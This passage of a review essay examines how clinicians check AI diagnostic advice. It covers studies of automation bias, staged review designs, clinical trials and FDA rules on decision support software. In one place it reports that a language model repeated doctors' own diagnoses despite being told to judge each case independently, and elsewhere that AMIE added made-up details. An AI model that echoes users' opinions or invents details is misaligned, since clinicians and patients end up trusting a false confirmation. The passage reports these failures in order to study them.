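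Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and the small numbers. The resistance figures are based on 48 decisions, and the 95% interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The gap between 34.8% and 92.0% is probably too large to be chance, but its cause is unresolved. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a model's answers. This supports their reading, though the participants weren't experts and the experiment measured stated trust, not changed decisions.

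The study also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, and none that only got a second look at the question, so it can't show how much the citations contributed to the gain in accuracy. A second look by itself seems to have achieved little, since all 110 corrections came in cases where CORA was right. In another 44 cases, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong. No physician then found the right answer, even with passages from guidelines or a textbook on the screen, though these may have been the hardest questions.

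The study may also overstate CORA's accuracy, because Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of questions for which the system rated the evidence it had found as sufficient.

### When a convincing explanation is evidence

These results conflict less than they seem to. For an explanation to help someone catch an error, it has to be less convincing when the answer is wrong. How much less can be put into numbers:

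$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction measures the explanation's contribution. If it is 1, a convincing explanation is no evidence that the answer is right, although it may still persuade people.

CORA's fraction can be worked out from the 192 questions that three physicians rated. CORA answered 168 of them correctly and 24 incorrectly, so the odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1. A majority of the raters found a supporting passage for 143 of the right answers (85%) and 11 of the wrong ones (46%). The fraction is therefore about 1.9. A supporting passage raised the odds to 13 to 1, and the lack of one lowered them to about 2 to 1. The citations were informative, but nearly half of CORA's wrong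 answers came with a passage that seemed to support them, which can happen when a passage covers the right disease and drug but doesn't settle which answer is correct.

In the mole experiment, the fraction was probably close to 1 for lay readers. GPT-4V had to justify whatever diagnosis it received, and it could nearly always find something in the photograph to mention. To discount such an explanation, a reader has to know how common each sign is in harmless moles, which physicians are more likely to know. So it is plausible that the physicians really were harder to mislead, though the experiment is weak evidence for it.

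The radiologists had both the expertise and the image, yet they repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they didn't. The reasoning may have made little difference because they could check a diagnosis without it. A radiologist who reads "brain metastases" can look for them on the scan. The physicians using CORA had text-only questions and no patient to examine, so they could check its answer only against their own knowledge and the passages it had chosen.

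If this is right, displayed reasoning should help most when a doctor can't easily check the recommendation but can check the steps, and when a wrong recommendation usually requires a false step. The case of the woman with the missed blood clot is an example, because "order D-dimer" doesn't look wrong, but she could contradict "no previous clot". None of the three studies included a task like this. The idea is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test.

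None of these studies tested stage-by-stage checking, either. The radiologists received the chain of thought in one piece, together with its conclusion. GPT-4V wrote the explanations of the skin photographs after the classifier had chosen the diagnosis, so they weren't steps towards it. Chanda and colleagues came closest, because their physicians had to judge each passage before giving a final answer. But those physicians had already seen CORA's answer, and rejecting a passage didn't make CORA re-evaluate it.

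A fair test would give every doctor the same recommendations, so that the model's accuracy couldn't differ between groups as it did for the radiologists. Some doctors would see only the recommendation, some would see the full record at once, and some would have to confirm each stage before seeing the next. The researchers would plant errors at known stages, including omissions such as the old letter, and would record what each doctor thought before seeing any advice. Chanda and colleagues propose something similar for citations, pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only share their topic, or contradict them.

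## Arranging the clinician's review

Until someone runs such a test, designers have only partial evidence on how to arrange the review. They must decide whether the doctor gives an opinion before or after seeing the AI's, which stages she has to confirm, how much of the reasoning to show her, and what to tell her about how often the system is right.

### Who commits first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw GPT-4's diagnoses and suggested next steps before they answered. The others answered first, then saw the AI's output and could revise. The system could also set the doctor's diagnoses beside its own and criticise each of them. Two physicians scored the answers on a 19-point scale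 without knowing which group each answer came from.

Doctors who saw the AI first averaged 85%, while those who answered first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI. The three-point difference in final scores could be chance, since the interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 in favour of seeing the AI first. Xu and colleagues' skin experiments also found no clear effect of order on accuracy. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

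The model alone scored between 87% and 90%, so a doctor who simply copied it would have done well in this trial. That weakens the apparent case for showing the AI first. The averages don't separate out the cases in which the model was wrong, where committing to an answer first ought to help. They also don't show how much of the rise from 75% to 82% came from the AI, because no group took a second look without it.

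Everett and colleagues also found that a doctor's own answers can influence a language model's second opinion. The doctors pasted in their answers along with the case, and the prompt told the model to analyse the case independently before considering them, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt included them and 3% of the time when it didn't. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation is partly relying on a repeat of her own opinion. The remedy is to run the model on the case alone, store its answer, and show it after the doctor has entered hers.

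Committing first takes effort, and people may resent it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the design forced them to think before accepting it, but they rated the most effective designs worst. In the study by Everett and colleagues, though, the doctors who answered first took only about a minute longer per case, which could be chance, and 98% of them enjoyed working with the system. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, so they probably liked the idea to begin with.

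What happens after the two opinions are in may matter more than their order. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians diagnose ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam and then see advice from GPT-5.2. If the diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they didn't, the physician could revise. The groups differed only in what the screen said about responsibility:

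| Message about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders where physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

The last group's advantage over the control group was 12.5 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 20.7. With only 24 physicians in each group, the true effect could be much smaller, and the averages again mix right and wrong advice. The idea is still easy to implement and deserves another trial. Its weakness is that nobody rechecks a case where the doctor and the AI have made the same mistake.

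### Whether training is enough

Teaching doctors to be sceptical without changing the screen may not be enough, because experience only partly protects them from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

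A course on AI would be quicker than years of practice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial that compares trained physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with those who receive error-free ones. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants. The trial has no untrained group, so it can measure how much harm wrong advice does despite training, but not how much harm the training prevents.

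The same researchers followed with another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians trained in AI. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which leads the trial, describes the nudge as a reminder of the model's baseline accuracy plus a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The researchers probably didn't think training was enough, since they tested the nudge on physicians who had already been trained.

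Feedback doesn't seem to solve the problem quickly either. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 written cases, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and after every case the participants learned whether they had chosen correctly. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, along with about 84% of the correct ones. Their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole session. Vinas and colleagues (2026) similarly reported that 223 physicians did not learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI.

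The participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study did trust the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on the same scale. Some of them may have had doubts and accepted anyway. The form offered only "accept" and "reject", so a third button for "check this first" might let participants act on such doubts, though the study didn't test one.

None of these studies compared trained with untrained clinicians, so they don't show that training is useless. But hospital doctors often learn the outcome weeks later or never, so they have less chance to correct their habits than the participants had. Relying on training alone would therefore be a considerable risk for a hospital.

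### A physician who edits and approves

Google's guardrailed AMIE gives the physician a different job. The AI does the interview and the first assessment, and the physician reviews them later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the process, which has four steps:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text. It takes a history, asks questions to choose between the likeliest diagnoses, and then summarises what it has recorded so that the patient can correct it.
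2. Before each message goes out, a second component checks it for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. It can revise a message up to three times.
3. The system drafts a note in the usual medical order: what the patient reported, what someone measured or observed, the assessment, and the plan. It then drafts a message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps.
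4. A primary care physician sees the interview, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues tested this in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. Two groups of clinicians did the same interviews under the same restrictions, and experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them. A later study tested AMIE in a clinic.

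| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, who don't normally take a history by text while avoiding any hint of a diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians.

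The last row matters more for designing a review. In AMIE's 60 scenarios, the physicians' edits improved the list of diagnoses in four, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. Independent physicians rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half of AMIE's cases, and most often complained that the reviewer hadn't edited the note properly. So an experienced physician's signature is weak evidence that the review improved anything.

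The review can still be worthwhile. Physicians often added a warning that the patient might need more urgent care, and sometimes removed details the AI had made up. One such edit could do more good than several slightly worse lists of diagnoses do harm. Vedadi and colleagues didn't plant dangerous errors, so we can't tell from the study how many the physicians would have caught. The physicians also saw AMIE's diagnosis from the start. The note puts the patient's account and the findings before the assessment, so a designer could easily hide the assessment until the physician has entered her own, but the study didn't test this.

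Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study, and few doctors consult by typing, so a real clinic might save less.

Reviewing AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because AMIE wrote more. Physicians often shortened its notes, for example by deleting the justification for the diagnoses. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing how much text to show a reviewer. The deletions suggest that physicians did not need the justification in the finished note, though they may have found it useful while reading.

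### The system's record on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which gives recommendations for clinical systems, argues for showing the doctor how the system has performed on earlier cases that resemble the current one. If she knows only that the system is right 80% of the time, she can't tell whether the patient in front of her is one of the easy ones. The paper relies on an experiment with 272 participants, in which showing the record on similar cases improved decisions but stating the overall accuracy didn't.

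Those participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had them guess whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups of participants had help from an AI that was 80% accurate. To find the AI's record on similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to separate the people the AI had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. Each branch ended in a group of similar people, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about that group.

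| Shown to participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

The record on similar people beat the overall accuracy by only about two points. Compared with the prediction alone, it added one correct answer in 40. The AI's ordinary confidence score, which needs no second model, did at least as well. A test of all five groups together gives a p-value of about 0.06, so even these small differences are uncertain.

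*Beyond Confidence Scores* also describes the record as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". Behzad and colleagues' results don't support this. They chose the AI's eight mistakes so that four had a suitably low confidence score and four had a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw the score followed the wrong prediction less often when the score was low and more often when it was high. In those high-score cases, the record on similar people may have done slightly less harm than the confidence score, but the difference wasn't significant.

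Showing a predicted probability can still be more useful than adding text. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared the two on a reasoning task outside medicine. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its predicted probability gave the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw an explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy didn't differ clearly, partly because people who saw the explanation followed the AI more often when it was right.

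In a hospital, the system's record on similar cases must also include enough of them to be informative. If the system was right about 16 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy on such patients could be from about 56% to 94%, so the screen should show "16 of 20" instead of "80%". Someone also has to know which similarities matter. For the woman with the missed clot, the important group is patients with old letters that the software hasn't searched, and comparing patients by age and symptoms would not identify that group.

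### A review of the missed clot

Her case shows how these choices might fit together. The software missed the 2019 letter, so her Wells score comes to 3.0, which leads to a D-dimer test instead of a scan.

1. The software analyses the file without any input from the doctor and stores its record.
2. The doctor sees the question the software is trying to answer, along with the findings that could change the next test. One of them reads "no previous clot in this year's notes; older letters not searched". She asks the woman, who remembers the clot in her leg, and corrects the entry.
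3. The doctor enters how likely she thinks an embolism is and which test she would order.
4. The software recalculates the score and shows its recommendation, which is now the scan. If the doctor had chosen the D-dimer test, the screen would point out the disagreement and remind her that the decision is hers.

None of the studies above tested which stages a doctor should have to confirm, so the first two rows of this table are based on indirect evidence.

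| Output | What to do with it | Reason | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, and diagnoses not assessed | Confirm | MYCIN's builders found a wrong scheme much harder to correct than a wrong rule | None in these studies |
| Findings that could change the next test | Confirm | Automated checkers are weak on omissions, and the patient may know the answer | None in these studies |
| The doctor's own judgement | Enter before seeing the recommendation | The model can't influence it, and Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice | Order tested by Everett and colleagues, with no clear effect on overall accuracy |
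| Disagreement between doctor and software | Always show | Accuracy was highest with reminders at these points | One trial by Liu and Wu, 24 physicians per group |
| Record on similar patients | Show when there are enough cases | It helped slightly | Only on lay people, by Behzad and colleagues |
| Score calculation and guideline text | Show on request | A program can redo the sum, and long notes take longer to review | None in these studies |
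| Written argument for the diagnosis | Show on request | Physicians often deleted AMIE's | No comparison of lengths by Vedadi and colleagues |
| Overall accuracy | Leave out | It added 0.6 points to the prediction alone | Only on lay people, by Behzad and colleagues |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI claimed that a patient had a fever, and a participant objected that the case didn't mention one. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. A clinician who is confirming findings can catch a mistake like this without expertise in AI, as long as the finding appears on the screen and the measurement is nearby.

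But a doctor who has to confirm everything will soon click through without reading, much as doctors override drug alerts. The software can shorten the list by reversing each entry in turn and keeping only those that would change the next test. The woman's recorded Wells score is 3.0, and only three of the seven items could take her past the cut-off of 4 by themselves. A previous clot would bring her to 4.5. Signs of a clot in the leg, or a judgement that an embolism is at least as likely as anything else, would each bring her to 6.0. The doctor enters that judgement herself in the third step, which leaves two findings to confirm.

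This shortcut fails when two entries are wrong together. Cancer and coughing up blood are worth one point each, so either alone would raise the score only to 4.0, which is not above the cut-off. If the software missed both, the true score would be 5.0, but the doctor would not have had to confirm either.

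## Trials with clinicians and patients in realistic care

In a real visit, a clinician has to interview the patient and decide what to record, usually in a few minutes, whereas a written case comes with that work already done. Four studies from 2026 come closer to the conditions of a real visit. Two involved real patients, and one used simulated patients who could talk. In the fourth, physicians worked from written cases but could search the internet and consult the model as they liked. One study had no comparison group and the others compared AI with no AI, so none can isolate the effect of showing or checking the reasoning.

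### A history for the clinician to verify

Guardrailed AMIE interviewed actors and gave its diagnoses only to the physician. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A hundred adults with urgent but not emergency problems chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their appointments. AMIE took a history, much as it had with the actors, and then told the patient possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary that included the list of diagnoses, but not AMIE's reasoning or its management plan.

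A physician watched every chat by screen sharing and could stop it if it distressed the patient or might lead to harm. Nobody had to stop any of the 100 chats, but with a sample that small, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors made remarks to patients three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. They were also told to correct any errors with the patient straight after the chat, so the study can't show what would happen without supervision. The clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems.

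AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first suggestion was right for 55. Three internists established the eventual diagnosis by reviewing each patient's chart eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output. But the clinicians who had written in those charts could read AMIE's list, and for 52 patients no test confirmed the diagnosis. If a clinician adopted AMIE's suggestion and the problem went away by itself, the suggestion would count as correct. AMIE scored somewhat higher among the patients without a confirming test, though their problems may just have been easier to diagnose.

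The clinicians returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75% of the time and somewhat harmful once. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of these visits, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the changes were improvements. In interviews, clinicians described spending less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what AMIE had gathered. Doctors do similar work when they check staged reasoning. A count of the mistakes these clinicians found would have been useful.

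### Why the clinicians didn't see AMIE's reasoning

Brodeur and colleagues withheld the reasoning largely because it was too long to read before a visit. They didn't test whether clinicians could have used a shorter version.

The researchers did analyse the reasoning afterwards. After each message, AMIE had listed its current diagnoses with a probability for each. Its stated confidence rose as a chat went on, but was not clearly higher in the 55 chats where its first diagnosis turned out to be right than in the others. This suggests that AMIE's stated confidence wouldn't help a clinician decide which patients to recheck, though the analysis was exploratory, the study was small, and another language model extracted the probabilities from the text. Other systems may do better. The risks predicted by Jang and colleagues' TRIAGE were close to the rates at which patients died. Because systems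 may differ in this way, a hospital should measure how well its own system's probabilities match outcomes before displaying them.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that giving physicians the reasoning alone is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. They are inferring this, since no clinician in the study saw the reasoning. It also doesn't follow from the finding about confidence, because even if AMIE's probabilities are useless, the text beside them could contain a mistake that a clinician would notice, such as a wrong date for an operation. Spitzer and colleagues' study supports the prediction better, because its radiologists repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as with a bare answer. But those radiologists could skip the reasoning, which is harder for a clinician who has to confirm each stage.

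### More correct diagnoses and more confident errors

A clinician's own confidence can also be unreliable. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested RaDaR, a language model trained on about 154,000 real and synthetic cases. (This is not the Chen team that built DiagnosisGPT.) They randomised 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 of the physicians finished. Each physician diagnosed five cases from real hospital records, cut off before the diagnosis became clear. The physicians first worked alone, then tried the same cases again with either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR.

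Working alone, the two groups were right in 12% and 13% of cases. With help, accuracy rose to 28.0% in the search group and 49.4% in the RaDaR group, a difference of 21.4 points (interval 11.2 to 31.7). Time per case hardly differed. This is a large effect, though the graders also accepted answers that were only closely related to the true disease. Because every case was a rare disease, the trial couldn't measure how often RaDaR would lead a doctor to look for a rare disease in a patient with a common one.

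The harm appeared in the physicians' confidence. Among wrong diagnoses, 65.9% came with high confidence in the RaDaR group, compared with 27.1% in the search group. The percentages are precise enough to recover the counts:

| | Search only | Search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56 (28%) | 89 (49%) |
| Wrong, without high confidence | 105 (53%) | 31 (17%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (20%) | 60 (33%) |
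| **All answers** | **200** | **180** |

The RaDaR group made fewer mistakes overall, but a third of its answers were confident mistakes, compared with a fifth in the search group. Confident mistakes may be more dangerous, since a confident doctor is less likely to refer the patient. The analysis was exploratory and relied on the physicians' own ratings.

RaDaR writes out its reasoning by summarising the findings, listing candidate diseases and weighing each one. The main text of the paper doesn't say whether the physicians saw this reasoning. A larger model supplied reasoning for RaDaR's training examples. When it got a case wrong, Chen and colleagues gave it the correct disease and had it try again, so some of the examples were explanations written to fit a known answer. RaDaR may therefore have learned to argue for a diagnosis as well as to find one.

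Many tools for rare diseases first convert a patient's record into standardised terms for the abnormalities, then rank diseases from those terms. In the same paper, RaDaR placed the right disease among its first five for 66.9% of patients from one Beijing hospital when it received the full record, but for 35.1% when it received only the terms. RaDaR learned mostly from full descriptions, so the test probably exaggerates the loss. Even so, reducing a record to standardised terms at one stage can leave out much of what the next stage needs.

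### When the copilot was wrong

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested software that advises the doctor while the patient is still talking. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, the copilot showed the doctor a changing list of diagnoses with brief rationales, along with questions to ask and examinations to do. In the other 120, it ran but the doctor couldn't see its output. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

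Doctors gave at least one correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with the copilot and 65% without it. The adjusted difference was 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). When only the doctor's first diagnosis was counted, the difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds (11%) longer with the copilot.

Running the copilot out of sight also shows how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestion, which couldn't be determined in Spitzer and colleagues' study. The first and third rows of this table are derived from the published counts, assuming that the AI's suggestion was right whenever it wasn't counted as wrong.

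| | AI hidden | AI shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| AI wrong: doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| AI wrong: doctor's first diagnosis was right | about 14 of 47 (30%) | about 6 of 51 (12%) |

Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion agreed with it more often than those who didn't, by 18 percentage points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong, so there is no sign that the rationales helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. The increase for wrong suggestions could be due to chance, since the adjusted interval runs from -2.7 to +36.8 points, and the last row is based on very few consultations. No group saw the diagnoses without the rationales, so the rationales may have helped, done harm or gone unread.

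The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller in a clinic, because the doctors couldn't look anything up in either condition and Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot. The copilot seemed to help most with the hardest cases and do slight harm with the easiest. But the study measured difficulty by how badly doctors had done without the AI, so a case could count as hard because a few doctors were unlucky with it. That alone would make the AI look more helpful on hard cases.

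### Patients in Kenya

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried several ways of checking its clinicians' decisions. It began with decision trees in its records software, but these couldn't cover the variety of patients. It then added a language model, AI Consult, which gave feedback when clinicians asked for it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes a single button with a choice of four prompts, one of which produced several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, treatments and gaps in the history.

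A clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to press the button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers a later version that checks decisions at set points in the visit. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Of these systems, it comes closest to staged checking in real care, but the roles are reversed, with the clinician making each decision and the AI checking it. She therefore commits herself before any advice appears, but she still has to judge whether the AI's objection is right.

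*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports on Penda's trial with 103 clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, in 16 clinics. The trial randomly assigned 52 of them to work with the AI and 51 to work without it, and they saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and symptoms that don't go away. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

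After statistical adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI as without it, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Michigan Public (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant, which is easy to misread because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the AI. If treatment fails for 2% of patients without the AI, the interval corresponds to between about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients and about two more. Reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the AI.

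Six Kenyan family physicians also graded the clinicians' notes and judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the AI. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. The grades may reflect better decisions, but they also depend on how carefully the clinicians wrote their notes. If the AI reminds a clinician to record a finding, the note improves even when the patient gets the same care.

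The AI costs 4 cents per patient, so it could be worth having even if its benefit is small, but proving a small benefit is expensive. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

### The missing trial

None of these studies kept the model's answers the same and varied only whether the reasoning came in stages that the clinician had to check. A trial that did could enroll far fewer than 139,000 people because it wouldn't have to wait for patients to get worse. Its main outcome would be how often clinicians resist incorrect advice, which is known as soon as they give their final answers.

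Suppose resistance is 65% with an ordinary display, about what Chanda and colleagues measured, and staging raises it to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85\times(0.2275+0.1875)}{0.10^2} \approx 326$$

relevant decisions, where $p_1$ is 0.65 and $p_2$ is 0.75. In Chanda and colleagues' study, only 48 decisions out of 736 (6.5%) were relevant, with the doctor right at first and the AI wrong. An arm would therefore need about 5,000 decisions in all. At 16 per doctor, as in that study, this means more than 300 doctors in each arm, whereas Chanda and colleagues had 46 in total. If staging raised resistance by only five points, each arm would need about 21,000 decisions.

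These figures treat every decision as independent, but some doctors habitually defer to software and others habitually ignore it. To allow for this, the number of decisions has to be multiplied by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of relevant decisions per doctor and $\rho$ measures how alike one doctor's decisions are. With natural errors, each doctor would make only about one relevant decision in 16 cases, so the correction is tiny. It grows when doctors see more errors.

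### Planting errors, and what it costs

Researchers can shrink the trial by showing doctors wrong AI advice more often. They can write false advice for cases that doctors usually get right, or run the model on thousands of old cases and show doctors a set with an unusually large share of its real mistakes. The table assumes 16 cases per doctor and an invented value of 0.1 for $\rho$.

| Source of errors | AI wrong | Doctor first right when AI wrong | Decisions per arm | Doctors per arm |
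|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, as in Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 52% | 5,020 | 314 |
| Real mistakes, shown more often | 30% | 52% | 2,400 | 150 |
| Invented mistakes | 30% | 70% | 1,920 | 120 |
| Invented mistakes | 50% | 70% | 1,360 | 85 |

The trial can be smallest if the AI is wrong in half the cases, but that leaves few cases for measuring whether doctors adopt correct advice. If doctors' first answers are wrong in 30% of cases, each arm would have about 200 decisions where correct advice could fix a wrong answer, compared with 400 if the AI is given invented mistakes in only 30% of cases. The trial needs to measure both how often doctors adopt correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because staging might just make them reject more advice overall.

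Frequent wrong advice makes a trial less realistic mainly because it changes how much doctors trust the software. A doctor who meets wrong advice every two or three cases will soon become suspicious. Resistance to wrong advice might then reach 90% in both arms, leaving little room for staging to improve it. In a clinic where the software is wrong once in 50 cases, the same doctor might stop reading the stages altogether. Starting with a long run of correct advice, as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with mammograms, would help, but it takes up the doctors' time.

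Invented mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Using the model's real mistakes avoids this problem but requires about 30 more doctors per arm. Either way, the trial needs many different mistakes, because if every doctor saw the same five, the result might depend more on those five than on staging.

Researchers can't let planted errors reach real patients, and doctors can't question a written case. The woman whose old letter the software missed could have told her doctor about the clot, so a trial using only written cases would miss one of the best ways to catch the error. Simulated patients like those in Madrid could answer questions, but they would need close checking. Cusacovich and colleagues found that theirs had strayed from their instructions in 16 of the 260 consultations.

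A trial with real patients would have to rely on errors the AI makes naturally. As these become rarer with better models, the trial would need to be larger. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases and the doctor's initial answer were right in 52% of those, each arm would need about 31,000 decisions.

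## What the law requires reviewers and applicants to be shown

Several rules already depend on somebody understanding an AI's output. In medicine that is mostly the clinician, who has to judge a recommendation before acting on it, while in lending it is mostly the applicant, who has to learn why the lender refused her.

A clinician needs only reasons she can check against the patient, even if the software reached its answer some other way. A loan applicant needs the reasons that determined the decision, because she may want to correct a mistake, improve her chances next time or find out whether the lender discriminated against her. So medical law tends to emphasise verifiability, while lending law tends to emphasise faithfulness to how the decision was made, which is harder to provide.

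### When American software escapes device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress took some decision support out of the definition. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software escapes if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
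2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, which can be about the patient or from a source such as a guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on the software.

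A product that fails the test isn't banned, but its maker has to meet the rules for devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. Roughly, the FDA oversees a product when a professional can't examine each of its recommendations.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation of the statute. The FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It replaces guidance from 2022 that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Unlike the statute, the guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it is taking a risk.

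The first criterion settles many cases regardless of the software's reasoning. The pneumonia software that reads a chest X-ray is a device, however well it explains its results. DeepRare, the system for rare diseases, would be a device when it reads a file of genetic variants, because the FDA treats such files as patterns, but it might not be one when it reads only a doctor's description. How often a measurement is taken can also matter. A single heart rate taken at a visit is medical information, but software that analyses hourly readings to spot a patient getting worse is a device.

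The third criterion excludes software that advises patients directly. The version of AMIE that discussed possible diagnoses with patients in Boston would therefore fail, but a version that sent its diagnoses only to the physician might not. Software also fails if it issues a specific directive instead of options. However, under the 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

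### What counts as the basis for a recommendation

The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring a staged record. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by describing the product's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how it works, what data they used to develop it, and how it performed in validation. For each patient, the output should include the relevant details and identify any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

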